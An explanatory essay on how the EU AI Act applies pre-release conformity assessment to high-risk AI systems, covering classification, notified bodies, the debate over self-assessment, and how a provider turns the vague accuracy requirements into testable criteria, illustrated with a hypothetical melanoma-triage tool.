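# Assessing AI systems before deployment when they are complex, biased, unpredictable or partly autonomous

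## What is checked before release, and why AI strains the method

Conformity assessment is the procedure a maker or an outside body uses to show that a product meets its legal requirements. Most people know it only from the letters CE on a toy or a phone charger. Lawyers call this check *ex ante* because it comes before anyone sells or uses the product. Any inspections, fines and lawsuits that follow are *ex post*. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, extends the procedure to AI systems it classes as high-risk, either because of their role in a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of what people use them for, such as hiring.

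### How it works for a bicycle helmet

European law on protective equipment sets only a general *essential requirement* for helmets, that they absorb enough shock to protect the head, and leaves the thickness of the foam to the maker. A committee of engineers, manufacturers and other interested parties drafts a technical standard that supplies the detail. The main part of the helmet standard is a drop test, in which a laboratory straps the helmet to a metal head, drops it on an anvil and measures how much of the shock gets through. A standard that the European Commission has requested and then cites in the EU's Official Journal is a *harmonised standard*. A helmet that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

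EU product law offers sixteen procedures, known as modules, for checking products. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from CEN-CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, sets them out. In the lightest procedure, *internal control*, the maker does everything itself, as with sunglasses. For a helmet, the maker submits a specimen to a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a state has designated for the job. The notified body examines the design and the specimen and certifies the type. The maker must then make every helmet to that type. It signs a declaration of conformity, puts on the CE mark and may sell the helmet anywhere in the EU. After that, market surveillance authorities follow up complaints, inspect, demand documents and, if a helmet turns out to be dangerous, order it off the market.

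The AI Act keeps this arrangement but changes some names. The maker becomes the *provider*, whoever develops an AI system or commissions one, and brings it to market under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital or an employer. The provider declares an *intended purpose*, which covers the intended use and its context and conditions, and the assessment measures the system against that purpose. A notified body takes part in assessing only some high-risk systems.

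### What the method takes for granted

This method works for helmets because of four unstated assumptions. Engineers can specify in advance what a good helmet does. One specimen represents every unit off the production line. A drop onto an anvil resembles a fall onto a kerb closely enough. The helmet a cyclist wears two years later is still the same, apart from some ageing, as the one the laboratory tested. None of these assumptions holds perfectly, but the departures are small and engineers know roughly how large they are.

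Ordinary software strained these assumptions before machine learning did. Copies of a program do not vary as manufactured goods do, so any copy can represent the rest, but one test run cannot show how the program will behave in every run. According to CEN-CENELEC, notified bodies working under the EU's former medical device directives did not consider it enough to examine a specimen when a device contained software, because nobody can test software exhaustively. They also wanted to audit the maker's whole *quality management system*, its documented procedures for designing, testing, releasing and correcting its products. The current rules no longer require this audit, but the committee still knows of no maker of software devices that chooses the specimen route, though this is an impression rather than a survey finding. The AI Act takes a similar approach, and its procedures rely much more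 on the provider's controls and documentation than on a specimen.

### Five properties that cause trouble

Complexity and opacity weaken the assumption that someone can write down the right behaviour and recognise it on inspection. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the draft AI Act, treats complexity as a matter of how many components a system has and how they interlink, and opacity as a limit on how much of its workings a human mind can grasp. It gives the example of recruitment, where whether a rejection was lawful depends on how the employer reached it, so an authority that suspects discrimination has to reconstruct how the decision was made. A drop test can show that a helmet is good whatever its foam is made of, but checking a hiring tool's results is not enough, because it can reject the right number of people for a forbidden reason. The Commission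 noted that a system may have only some of the features that cause such problems.

A test can miss bias when its data don't represent the people the system will be used on. A system that has learned mainly from data about men may serve women worse, and the test will not reveal this if its data have the same gap. The European Commission's white paper of February 2020, *On Artificial Intelligence*, cited research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru on programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, which made few errors on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women. An average can hide such a difference. For example, if a program errs on 30% of the faces in a group that makes up a twentieth of the test set, and on 1% of the rest, its overall error rate is about 2.5%, which looks respectable. Helmet laboratories face a small version of this problem because heads differ, and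 they deal with it by testing several sizes. The ways in which people differ are much harder to list for a program that reads faces or CVs.

"Unpredictability" covers three different things, and they call for different checks.

One difficulty in testing AI systems is randomness. A language model commonly picks each word at random, with likelier words picked more often, so the same question can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Passing a test once therefore proves little, and the assessor has to estimate how often the model gives harmful answers.

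An AI system can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, even if its outputs are not random. The object recognition in a car may give the same output every time it receives the same image and still misread something on the road that appeared in neither its training nor its tests. Because repeating the old tests would not reveal such an error, testers have to try a wider range of inputs, and nobody can be sure when the range is wide enough.

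Some systems also keep learning after release. A fraud filter that updates on each day's transactions will have changed by autumn from the version the assessor examined in spring. The European Commission observed in its white paper that existing safety law focuses on the risks present when a product goes on sale, and so deals poorly with risks that arise later from learning or an ordinary software update.

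The European Commission's impact assessment does not separate these causes. Its table of AI's characteristics has a single row for continuous adaptation and unpredictability, and it attributes the surprises to systems that learn while they operate. That explanation is too narrow, because a model whose provider has frozen every parameter still draws its words at random and still meets inputs that no one thought of. The distinction matters in law because rules about change cover only the surprises that come from change. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, contains one such rule. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new duties start, it may keep selling units of the same "type and model" without a new assessment, as long as the design stays the same. The rule assumes that units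 of the same design will behave alike, as helmets do. This assumption suits a frozen model well enough, but it suits a system much less well if its behaviour drifts while its design stays the same on paper.

A partly autonomous system makes decisions or takes actions with little or no human intervention. Suppose a benefits office uses a model that wrongly recommends refusal for one applicant in fifty. If a caseworker has to review each refusal before it takes effect, some of those errors will be caught. If refusals take effect at once, every error reaches an applicant, even though the model and its test score are the same. Assessors therefore need to test the model together with the people and routines around it, which the provider may never see. Autonomous systems also help to shape the situations they have to handle. A car that brakes late faces a different situation a second later than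 one that brakes early, so a fixed set of recorded scenes cannot fully represent real driving.

### Where the list comes from

EU officials grouped these properties together, and the grouping changed from one document to the next. The European Commission's white paper listed opacity, complexity, unpredictability and partially autonomous behaviour as features that can make it hard to verify whether AI complies with laws on fundamental rights. The white paper describes bias as a risk but does not include it in that list.

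It had joined the list by the autumn of 2020, when the Council of the European Union, in which the national governments sit, was negotiating a text on AI and fundamental rights. The Council's *Conclusions on the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2020), a draft dated 24 September, moves the sentence containing the list from a paragraph about requirements for AI systems to one about risks to rights. The final version of 21 October, the Council's *Presidency conclusions* (2020), calls for action on "opacity, complexity, bias, a certain degree of unpredictability and partially autonomous behaviour", both to keep automated systems compatible with fundamental rights and to make legal rules easier to enforce.

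The Council never adopted this text because formal conclusions needed consensus and one government objected to the term "gender equality". Agence Europe identified that government as Poland in *Adoption of EU Council Presidency conclusions on Charter of Fundamental Rights*. The presidency instead issued the text in its own name, with 26 delegations supporting or at least not opposing it. Nobody seems to have disputed the substance of the sentence about AI.

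The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, repeated the October list nearly word for word but applied it only to "certain AI systems". The impact assessment of the same day listed dependence on data instead of bias. This is arguably the better analysis, since bias is a result and the data are one of its causes.

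By July 2026 the list no longer included complexity or autonomy. Recital 37 of the amending regulation (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles) gives the risks inherent to AI as "bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy", together with exposure to attack and lack of transparency. The list probably changed because its purpose did. In 2020 officials wanted to explain why existing law was hard to enforce against AI. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union wanted to explain what the AI Act adds to product rules that manufacturers already follow, so they named things a provider can test for and reduce. Autonomy is still part of the Act's definition of an AI system, and human oversight is still among its requirements, but anyone who used recital 37 as a checklist would miss autonomy.

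### Why check beforehand at all?

For most products and services, courts and regulators act once something has gone wrong. The argument for an earlier check rests on harms that this arrangement handles badly. Some harms are irreversible, such as a death on the road. Others are so diffuse that hardly anyone complains. If a thousand applicants each lose a small chance of an interview, most will never find out. Some victims do find out but cannot prove the harm. The European Commission's impact assessment emphasises this last difficulty. European law on discrimination, data protection and consumer rights relied mainly on remedies after the event, but nothing required the makers and users of AI to keep records showing how a system reached its decisions. A harmful system could therefore violate rights on a large scale before any authority stepped in, and the authority might then be unable to establish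 a breach.

A check before release helps here indirectly by requiring the provider to create records, which investigators can use later even if the check caught nothing. This argument for checks depends less than the others on anyone predicting what will go wrong.

The first objection to assessment before release is cost and delay. Documentation, testing and outside examiners cost money, which is hardest on small firms, and people go without a useful system while it is delayed. The EU responded by limiting the requirements to high-risk uses. The European Commission's white paper gave hospital appointment scheduling as an example of a use to exclude, even though healthcare as a whole is a risky sector. In the public consultation, 42.5% of respondents supported this restriction and 30.6% had doubts, with civil society organisations more often opposed than in favour. Preparing for the rules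 has also taken longer than planned. In 2021 the Commission assumed that a large set of harmonised standards could be ready within three to four years. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union acknowledged that standards and national authorities were late and the burden "heavier than expected", and they moved the start of the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

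Weak foresight is the more serious objection, because more money and time would not remove it. Professor Moore, who represents European trade unions on the committee that drafts standards for the AI Act, raises it in *Inside the Black Box* (2025), a piece for the Institute for the Future of Work. Moore argues that safety regulation normally deals with predictable uses and accidents. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which Moore says nobody can quantify when the hazards are unpredictable and the future surroundings unknown. This is too strong for randomness, which an assessor can measure by running the system many times, but it is close to right for unfamiliar inputs and for learning after release. The Commission had conceded part of the point in its white paper, warning that systems that learn may need repeated assessments and that some requirements,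 such as the duty to inform users, are not suited to checking in advance.

Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, thought the draft Act was a good starting point. They rejected critics' complaints that it would stifle innovation and that it would leave the large technology companies almost untouched. But they worried that some of its concepts were too vague to verify and that safeguards were weak where providers assess themselves.

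The Commission considered relying only on checks before release or only on enforcement afterwards, but chose to combine them. It judged that the combination dealt best with risks to safety, risks to rights and weak enforcement. No one had tested the alternatives side by side, but the limits of foresight support this judgement, because assessors can look before release only for the failures they can imagine. Other failures come to light in use, if someone is watching, after they have already affected somebody.

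## Deciding whether an assessment is required and who performs it

A provider starts with Article 6 of the AI Act to find out whether its system is high-risk and so needs a conformity assessment. The article has one rule for products and another for listed uses.

Under the product rule, a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a *safety component* of a product, such as a lift, that falls under one of the European laws in Annex I of the Act, or be such a product itself, as diagnostic software can be. That law must also require a third party, known as a notified body, to assess the product. Under the rule on uses, a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, unless an exemption applies. The list has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

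Official guidance on borderline cases has been slow to arrive. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not come out until 19 May. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), a newsletter issue, the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. The final text will not be binding. The general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The drafts also predate the July 2026 amendments, which changed the definition of a safety component.

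### When a listed use is exempt

A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists four situations, any one of which is enough to qualify. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications. It may improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter. It may look for patterns in past decisions, for example to flag that a teacher's marks have drifted from their usual level, as long as it does not replace or sway the teacher's judgement without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the file.

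The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will do a job. A tool that ranks job applicants does this, so its provider cannot claim the exemption by arguing that the ranking is only a suggestion to the recruiter.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, without needing anyone's approval. A provider that thinks its system qualifies must write down its reasoning before release, enter the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to any authority that asks. The original Act also required the database entry to include a short summary of the grounds. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed this requirement to reduce paperwork, so outsiders can see which of the four situations a provider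 relies on but not why. The change seems to save providers little work, since they must still write out their full reasoning, and it removes the quickest way for outsiders to spot a weak claim.

### What counts as a safety component

A component counts as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. In 2026 the European Union kept both criteria and added that a component fulfils a safety function where its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. Because providers declare the intended purpose, they largely decide whether a component meets the first criterion. A new paragraph in Article 6 also excludes systems used solely for assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety.

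The next paragraph reverses much of this, because a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component whatever its purpose. In a lift, for example, software that sends the nearest car to a caller is not a safety component, because it serves efficiency and its failure only makes people wait. Software that checks whether the doorway is clear is a safety component because that is its purpose. Software that reduces the motor's speed to save electricity also serves efficiency, but it is a safety component if a fault in it could stop the car above the landing and trip someone.

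The amendment therefore narrowed the class less than its list of exclusions suggests. It excludes convenience features that fail harmlessly and also seems to exclude features whose failure would damage only property, because the paragraph that limits the exclusions refers only to health and safety.

A further change affects products that need a notified body for reasons unrelated to health and safety. Wireless equipment, for example, may need one because it could disturb other users of the radio spectrum. Such equipment no longer meets the second condition of the product rule, so that rule does not make the AI inside it high-risk.

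The second condition has a deeper weakness. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, object that it takes each product's risk rating from a law that was mostly written without AI in mind. If that law does not require a notified body, an AI safety component in the product is not high-risk, even when the AI is what makes the product dangerous. Their strongest example is custom-made medical devices, most of which are exempt from outside assessment under medical device law. Some of these devices are programs whose treatment advice could lead to a patient's death. Because the AI in them is not classed as high-risk, their makers avoid all of the AI Act's requirements, not only the outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably overlooked this, and the July amendments did not fix it.

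### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 43, the assessment procedure depends on why the system is high-risk. For the seven Annex III headings other than biometrics, the provider uses internal control, which means it checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and monitoring plan against the requirements.

Biometric systems under Annex III are those that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical or behavioural traits, or infer their emotions. The provider of such a system may use internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards in full or, where these fall short, *common specifications*, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the provider's quality system and documentation. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes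 the notified body's place.

AI in a regulated product goes through that product's own assessment procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. This avoids two parallel assessments of the same product, but the procedure then depends on the product and hardly at all on the AI. Jacobs and colleagues reviewed the options in each law and found all sixteen EU assessment modules in use. The module closest to the AI Act's own notified-body procedure combines an audit of the whole quality system with an examination of the design, and they found it only in the laws on lifts and cableways. Many of the other modules examine the product without auditing the organisation that makes it.

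The Commission proposed to fix this by requiring an audit of the quality system in every case. Its proposal also dropped the provisions on examining the AI system's documentation and testing the system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would replace one gap with another, because under some product laws a notified body could then audit the organisation without examining the AI. The European Union adopted the audit and kept the examination. If a system is both part of a regulated product and a listed use, the product's procedure applies.

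### High-risk AI in a product the maker assesses itself

A high-risk component does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body, even though the product's need for one is part of what makes the component high-risk. Some product laws, including those for toys, require a notified body only if the manufacturer has not followed harmonised standards. Suppose a ride-on toy car has a camera system that brakes before obstacles. If the maker has followed the toy standards, it does its own assessment of the car. If it has not, a notified body must examine a specimen.

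Jacobs and colleagues argue that the braking system is high-risk even when its maker follows the standards, although on a literal reading of Article 6 it is not, because nothing then requires a third-party assessment. Article 43 lets the manufacturer of a high-risk product assess it alone if standards also cover the AI requirements, and that permission would be pointless if self-assessed products could never be high-risk. They conclude that classification should assume the maker applied no standards. Recital 20 of the 2026 regulation supports their reading. According to the recital, a product containing high-risk AI need not automatically go to a notified body, which makes sense only if the maker can assess some such products itself.

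The toy maker must meet the AI Act's requirements either way, and it keeps its choice of procedure only if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements as well as standards for the toy. If none exist for AI when the duties start, no manufacturer can meet that condition, and a notified body must assess the toy car. The amended article complicates this by adding that a manufacturer need not choose a notified body "only because" its product includes a high-risk safety component. The two rules are consistent if the lack of AI standards counts as a separate reason to use a notified body, which is the better reading.

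### New dates, machinery and the AI Office

The high-risk requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to products. Because standards and national authorities were late, the European Union moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The rules on designating notified bodies kept their earlier date, so a body can qualify before anyone has to use it.

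The European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I so that manufacturers would not face two overlapping laws. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Most of the Act does not apply to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, so AI requirements for them have to come through each product's own law. The Commission must now write AI requirements into the machinery law, at a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

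Jacobs and colleagues found no timetable in the AI Act for amending the vehicle rules, whereas the Commission does have a deadline for machinery. If it misses that deadline, AI in machines will have to meet only the machinery law's existing safety rules.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and serve as a base for other systems. It now also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the Office is responsible for that assessment. The provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The provider pays that body directly.

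The arrangement will cover few systems. The regulation excludes systems that a company builds on its own model if they are connected with Annex I products, and among the listed uses only biometrics can require a notified body. The arrangement will still cover, for example, an emotion-recognition service that a model developer builds on its own model and sells, or face recognition that a large social network adds to its platform.

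### Four systems and their routes

| System | Why it is high-risk | Who assesses it | Duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | Listed use: employment | The provider | From 2 December 2027 |
| Remote face recognition | Listed use: biometrics | A notified body, or the provider if it has applied standards or common specifications in full | From 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic imaging software | Medical device that needs a notified body | A notified body, under medical device law | From 2 August 2028 |
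| Industrial robot with a safety function that keeps learning | Machinery that needs a notified body | A notified body, under machinery law | By 2 August 2028, through machinery law |

The provider of the CV tool still assesses it, even if the provider built it on its own language model. In that case the AI Office supervises the tool but has no third-party assessment to organise. A program that only converts CVs to a common layout may be exempt, but not if it also produces a score.

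Whether a face recognition system needs an assessment depends on its task. Annex III covers systems that pick a person out of a database from a distance, but not one-to-one checks, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner. Police use may be unlawful even if the system passes its assessment, because the Act bans live face recognition by police in public places except in narrow cases, which need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority.

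The class of imaging software under medical device law determines whether it is high-risk under the product rule and who assesses it. Software that informs a diagnosis normally falls in class IIa or higher, and for those classes a notified body takes part in the assessment. If the software were in class I, the lowest, its maker would in most cases declare conformity alone, and the software would not be high-risk under the product rule.

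The robot is the least certain of the four. Machinery law requires a notified body to assess safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This clearly covers a robot that keeps adjusting, on the factory floor, how close a person may come before it stops. If "self-evolving" means that learning continues after release, the rule may not cover a robot whose maker trained the same function once and then froze it. Jacobs and colleagues criticise the wording for covering only self-evolving systems. On the narrower reading, many robots with a frozen model could avoid outside assessment, although a frozen model can misjudge an unfamiliar scene as badly as any other model.

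### How many notified bodies there are

A testing company becomes a notified body when a national authority has checked its competence and independence and notified the Commission and the other member states. Member states must first designate these authorities, but Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, reported that some had still not formally done so a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025.

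Few candidates are known. DEKRA, a German testing company, has obtained accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council for all three kinds of biometric system. BSI (2026), its British counterpart, announced a temporary accreditation for biometric systems from the same council on 24 March 2026. Accreditation certifies that a company is competent and is the usual evidence in an application, but only designation by a state makes the company a notified body. *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high-risk biometric systems under AI Act*, a trade-press report by Biometric Update, therefore overstates DEKRA's status when it describes the company as the first organisation officially authorised to do such assessments. A provider looking for an examiner should check the Commission's NANDO database, which lists designated bodies, and read press releases about accreditation with care.

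It should also check what the notified body's designation covers. Annex XIV, which the European Union added in 2026, lists 22 codes for AI systems, and a notified body may assess only the kinds of system whose codes it holds. Eleven codes correspond to the product laws in Section A, three to the kinds of biometric system, and eight to types of technology. To assess the imaging software, for example, a notified body would need the codes for medical devices and for machine learning on images and video.

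Systems that learn from their environment have their own code, which reflects the fact that examining them takes different skills from examining a frozen classifier. Agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, appears only as an example in the last category, which is for emerging technologies that no other code covers. An agent built on a language model also fits the code for generative AI, so it is unclear whether its examiner needs one code or both. An examiner who is competent to judge generated text may not be competent to judge a system that books, buys or deletes things.

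A notified body that already assesses products under a product law may now assess high-risk AI in those products if its current designation involved checks on its independence and its competence in AI. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If the product law allows a single application, that application can cover both laws, and a body designated under several product laws applies only once.

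The deadline falls six months before the product duties start, and the regulation is unclear about what happens in between. Its recitals describe the temporary power as lasting 18 months, but the binding article requires the body only to apply by the end of that period. If the power lapses while applications are pending, makers of medical devices could face a shortage of examiners in the months when they need them most. The article's precedence over the recitals favours letting such bodies continue, but national authorities would do well to settle the point before 2028.

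### Should providers assess themselves?

Critics objected to the reliance on internal control as soon as the Commission proposed it. In 2021 the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and her fellow legal scholars called for more independent control before release, and vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, wanted outside assessors for high-risk systems. They argue that a provider that has spent two years on a product has an incentive not to discover that it may not sell it. Competition does little to correct this, because the people a hiring tool harms are not its customers. An employer will complain if the tool is slow, but is unlikely to notice that it rejects suitable applicants.

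In the memorandum that accompanied its 2021 proposal, the Commission defended letting providers assess their own systems on the grounds that the sector was innovative and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. One argument behind this defence is that providers know their systems best, including the gaps in the data and the versions that failed. This is true, and it is a good reason for providers to do most of the testing, as they do under either procedure, but not for them to be the only judges of the results.

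The other argument, about capacity, is stronger. Companies that certify lifts and pacemakers have much less experience of discrimination in hiring or school admissions than of physical hazards. If the law had required a notified body for every listed use, providers would probably have had to wait for the few that were ready. Both accreditations of spring 2026 were confined to biometrics, which suggests that the fear was reasonable. But a shortage of examiners justifies only a temporary rule. Article 43 of the Act allows the Commission to extend notified-body assessment to the other listed uses, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether the notified bodies have the capacity.

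The Act's treatment of standards is harder to defend. It lets providers of biometric systems assess themselves only when they have detailed standards to follow, but lets providers of hiring, education or welfare systems do so even without them. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the maker of a CV tool will decide both what "appropriate" accuracy means and whether its tool achieves it. A notified body would have to interpret the same vague wording, but it would not be trying to launch the product.

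Outside assessors have a conflict of interest too, because the companies they examine pay them. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised this. The AI Office procedure partly addresses the problem, because the provider applies to the Commission instead of hiring an assessor directly, but the provider still pays for the assessment.

Jacobs and colleagues are more concerned about what follows the first assessment. Under internal control, the provider checks its quality system once and no outsider later checks whether it follows its own procedures, whereas a notified body keeps the system under surveillance. All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which vets assessment companies, so they have a professional stake in outside assessment even though they write in their own names. Still, the Act itself makes this distinction, which matters most for systems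 whose behaviour changes after release.

Jacobs and colleagues point out that a CE mark does not protect providers from liability if their product turns out to be defective. This gives providers one reason to be strict with themselves, but the incentive is stronger for a robot that breaks someone's arm than for a hiring tool whose victims never learn why they were turned down.

On balance, the critics are right about listed uses that have no standards. It is less clear that notified bodies would catch many more faults, because nobody has compared the two procedures on similar AI systems. Market surveillance authorities could start to find out in 2028 by re-examining a random sample of self-assessed systems and publishing how many fail. That evidence would help the Commission decide whether to use its power to extend outside assessment.

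## Setting the criteria a system must meet

Whoever assesses a system, whether the provider or a notified body, needs criteria to measure it against. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", which is too vague to test directly. The Act leaves it mostly to the provider to turn this phrase into a claim that a test could prove wrong, and Article 9, on risk management, sets out the steps.

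### From intended purpose to residual risk

A hypothetical tool, for example, helps family doctors decide which patients with a worrying mole to send urgently to a dermatologist. The doctor photographs the mole, and the tool answers "refer urgently" or "low suspicion".

The provider first writes down the intended purpose in enough detail to rule out other uses: the system is for adults only, it takes photographs only from listed cameras, and the doctor makes the decision. The provider then adds *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning uses outside that purpose that are likely given how people ordinarily behave. A busy doctor may accept a "low suspicion" result without making their own judgement, or a nurse may take the photograph with a phone that is not on the list.

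The next step is to identify the hazards. CEN's *AI Risk Management*, a draft European standard from May 2026, distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here a wrong "low suspicion" answer. A hazardous situation arises when someone is exposed to the hazard, here when a doctor relies on that answer for a patient who has melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The harm is late treatment. The distinction is useful because the provider can act at each point, by making wrong answers rarer, making doctors less likely to rely on them, or shortening the delay in treatment when a doctor does.

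Article 9 ranks the measures. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add safeguards against what remains, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual is therefore no substitute for a feasible design change. Each measure needs a test, and the Act requires the provider to fix the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" beforehand. Otherwise it could look at the results and choose a pass mark that the tool happens to reach. For the mole tool, part of the plan might look like this, with invented figures:

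| Hazard | Measure | Claim to test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "low suspicion" answer | Tool recommends referral even at fairly low suspicion | It finds at least 90% of melanomas |
| Photograph from an unlisted phone | Tool rejects the photograph | It rejects at least 99% of such photographs |
| Doctor defers to the tool | Doctor records an opinion before seeing the answer | In staged consultations, doctors overrule at least 80% of planted errors |

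Some patients will still come to harm. The risk that remains after all the measures is called the *residual risk*, and the provider must judge it acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

### Turning "appropriate accuracy" into a claim

In statistics, accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are correct. The Act uses the word more broadly to mean how well a system does the task it was designed for. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) identify four choices implicit in the Act's accuracy requirement: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, what data to measure them on, and where to set the pass mark. Using melanoma detection as an example, they argue that each choice is partly a moral one because it determines which errors count and who bears the consequences.

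Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 patients show a mole to their doctor and 100 of them have melanoma. The tool finds 95 of the cancers and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy patients. It is right about 9,005 people, an accuracy of 90%. A program that always answered "low suspicion" would be right about 9,900 people, an accuracy of 99%, but would miss every cancer. Accuracy is therefore the wrong **metric** here. A better one is *recall*, the share of melanomas found, which is 95% for the tool and zero for the program.

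Recall is not enough on its own, because a tool that refers every patient scores 100%. The provider can add a limit on false alarms, which here affect 10% of healthy patients. It could also merge its metrics into a single score, such as the F-score, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged patients who have melanoma. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a merged score makes it hard for an outsider to see which kind of error the provider chose to tolerate. Separate limits are better for this tool, since missed cancers and needless referrals affect different people.

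The **population** matters just as much. In the doctors' practices, precision is only 9%, because 95 of the 1,085 flagged patients have melanoma. On a hospital archive in which half the patients had melanoma, the same tool would have a precision of about 90%. The archive might also hold more advanced cancers, which are easier to spot and would therefore raise recall. The criterion should therefore specify adults who see a family doctor about a mole, in the countries where the provider sells the tool. If a patient has several photographs, all of them should go into either the training data or the test data, because the test is meant to predict results for new patients.

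The provider must also document accuracy for each group on whom it intends to use the system. Balancing the test data separately by sex and by skin colour may not be enough. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, a test set can have the right share of women and the right share of Black patients and still contain very few Black women.

The obvious comparison for the **threshold** is current practice. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a tool that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should do better than dermatologists, while one that only supports family doctors might be acceptable even if it does less well. Suppose family doctors on their own refer 85% of melanomas at the first visit, and the provider sets the tool's minimum at 90%. The comparison informs that figure, but the provider still has to decide that missing one melanoma in ten is acceptable.

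The last part of a criterion is a **confidence level**. If the tool finds 380 of 400 melanomas in the test, its detection rate is 95%. Another 400 patients would have given a slightly different result, so the provider calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. Here the interval runs from about 92% to 97%, all of it above the minimum. In a group with only 40 melanomas, finding 38 is also 95%, but the interval runs from about 83% to 99%. Part of that range is below the minimum, so the provider has not shown that the tool is good enough for that group.

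The vague duty has now become a claim that can fail:

> Among adults who see a family doctor about a mole photographed with a listed camera, the tool finds at least 90% of melanomas and wrongly flags at most 15% of patients without melanoma. Overall and for each listed group, the entire 95% confidence interval is at or above 90% for the first rate and at or below 15% for the second.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work for uses as varied as those the Act covers, and that providers should instead document and justify their choices. That is right for the Act as a whole, but it doesn't rule out setting a minimum for one narrow use, such as sorting moles in family practice.

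### No official method for calculating risk

Judging the residual risk is harder than measuring recall, because the Act's definition of risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found that the Commission has presented no method for calculating risk, from its 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. They also show that "probability", "severity" and "combination" can each reasonably be interpreted in several ways.

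Probability depends on which event the provider counts. The mole tool misses five melanomas in 10,000 consultations, so the chance of a miss in one consultation is 1 in 2,000. If doctors use it 10,000 times a year, the chance that it misses at least one melanoma is over 99%. Both figures are correct, and a provider that wants to look safe will quote the one per consultation. Providers have even more freedom to choose a convenient estimate for harms that nobody has yet observed. A provider that relies only on past cases will estimate the probability of such a harm as zero, and the less data it collects, the more likely it is to get that result. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of convenient choice "risk hacking". They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

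Harms have no common unit of severity. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay someone €400 for unlawfully transferring personal data to another country, but it is hard to imagine a price for damage to democracy or free expression. Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking harms by how deeply they interfere with rights, which does not require pricing them.

The simplest way to combine severity and probability is to multiply them, but then a catastrophe with a tiny probability can look like a minor risk. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which considers how bad a harm would be before how likely it is. Their best evidence is the list of banned practices, some of which the Act prohibits however rarely they cause harm. This approach is less useful to a provider working through Article 9. The maker of the mole tool could use it to decide to look at missed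 cancers before needless referrals, but not to decide how many needless referrals are worth accepting to catch one more cancer.

### From legal requirements to checks

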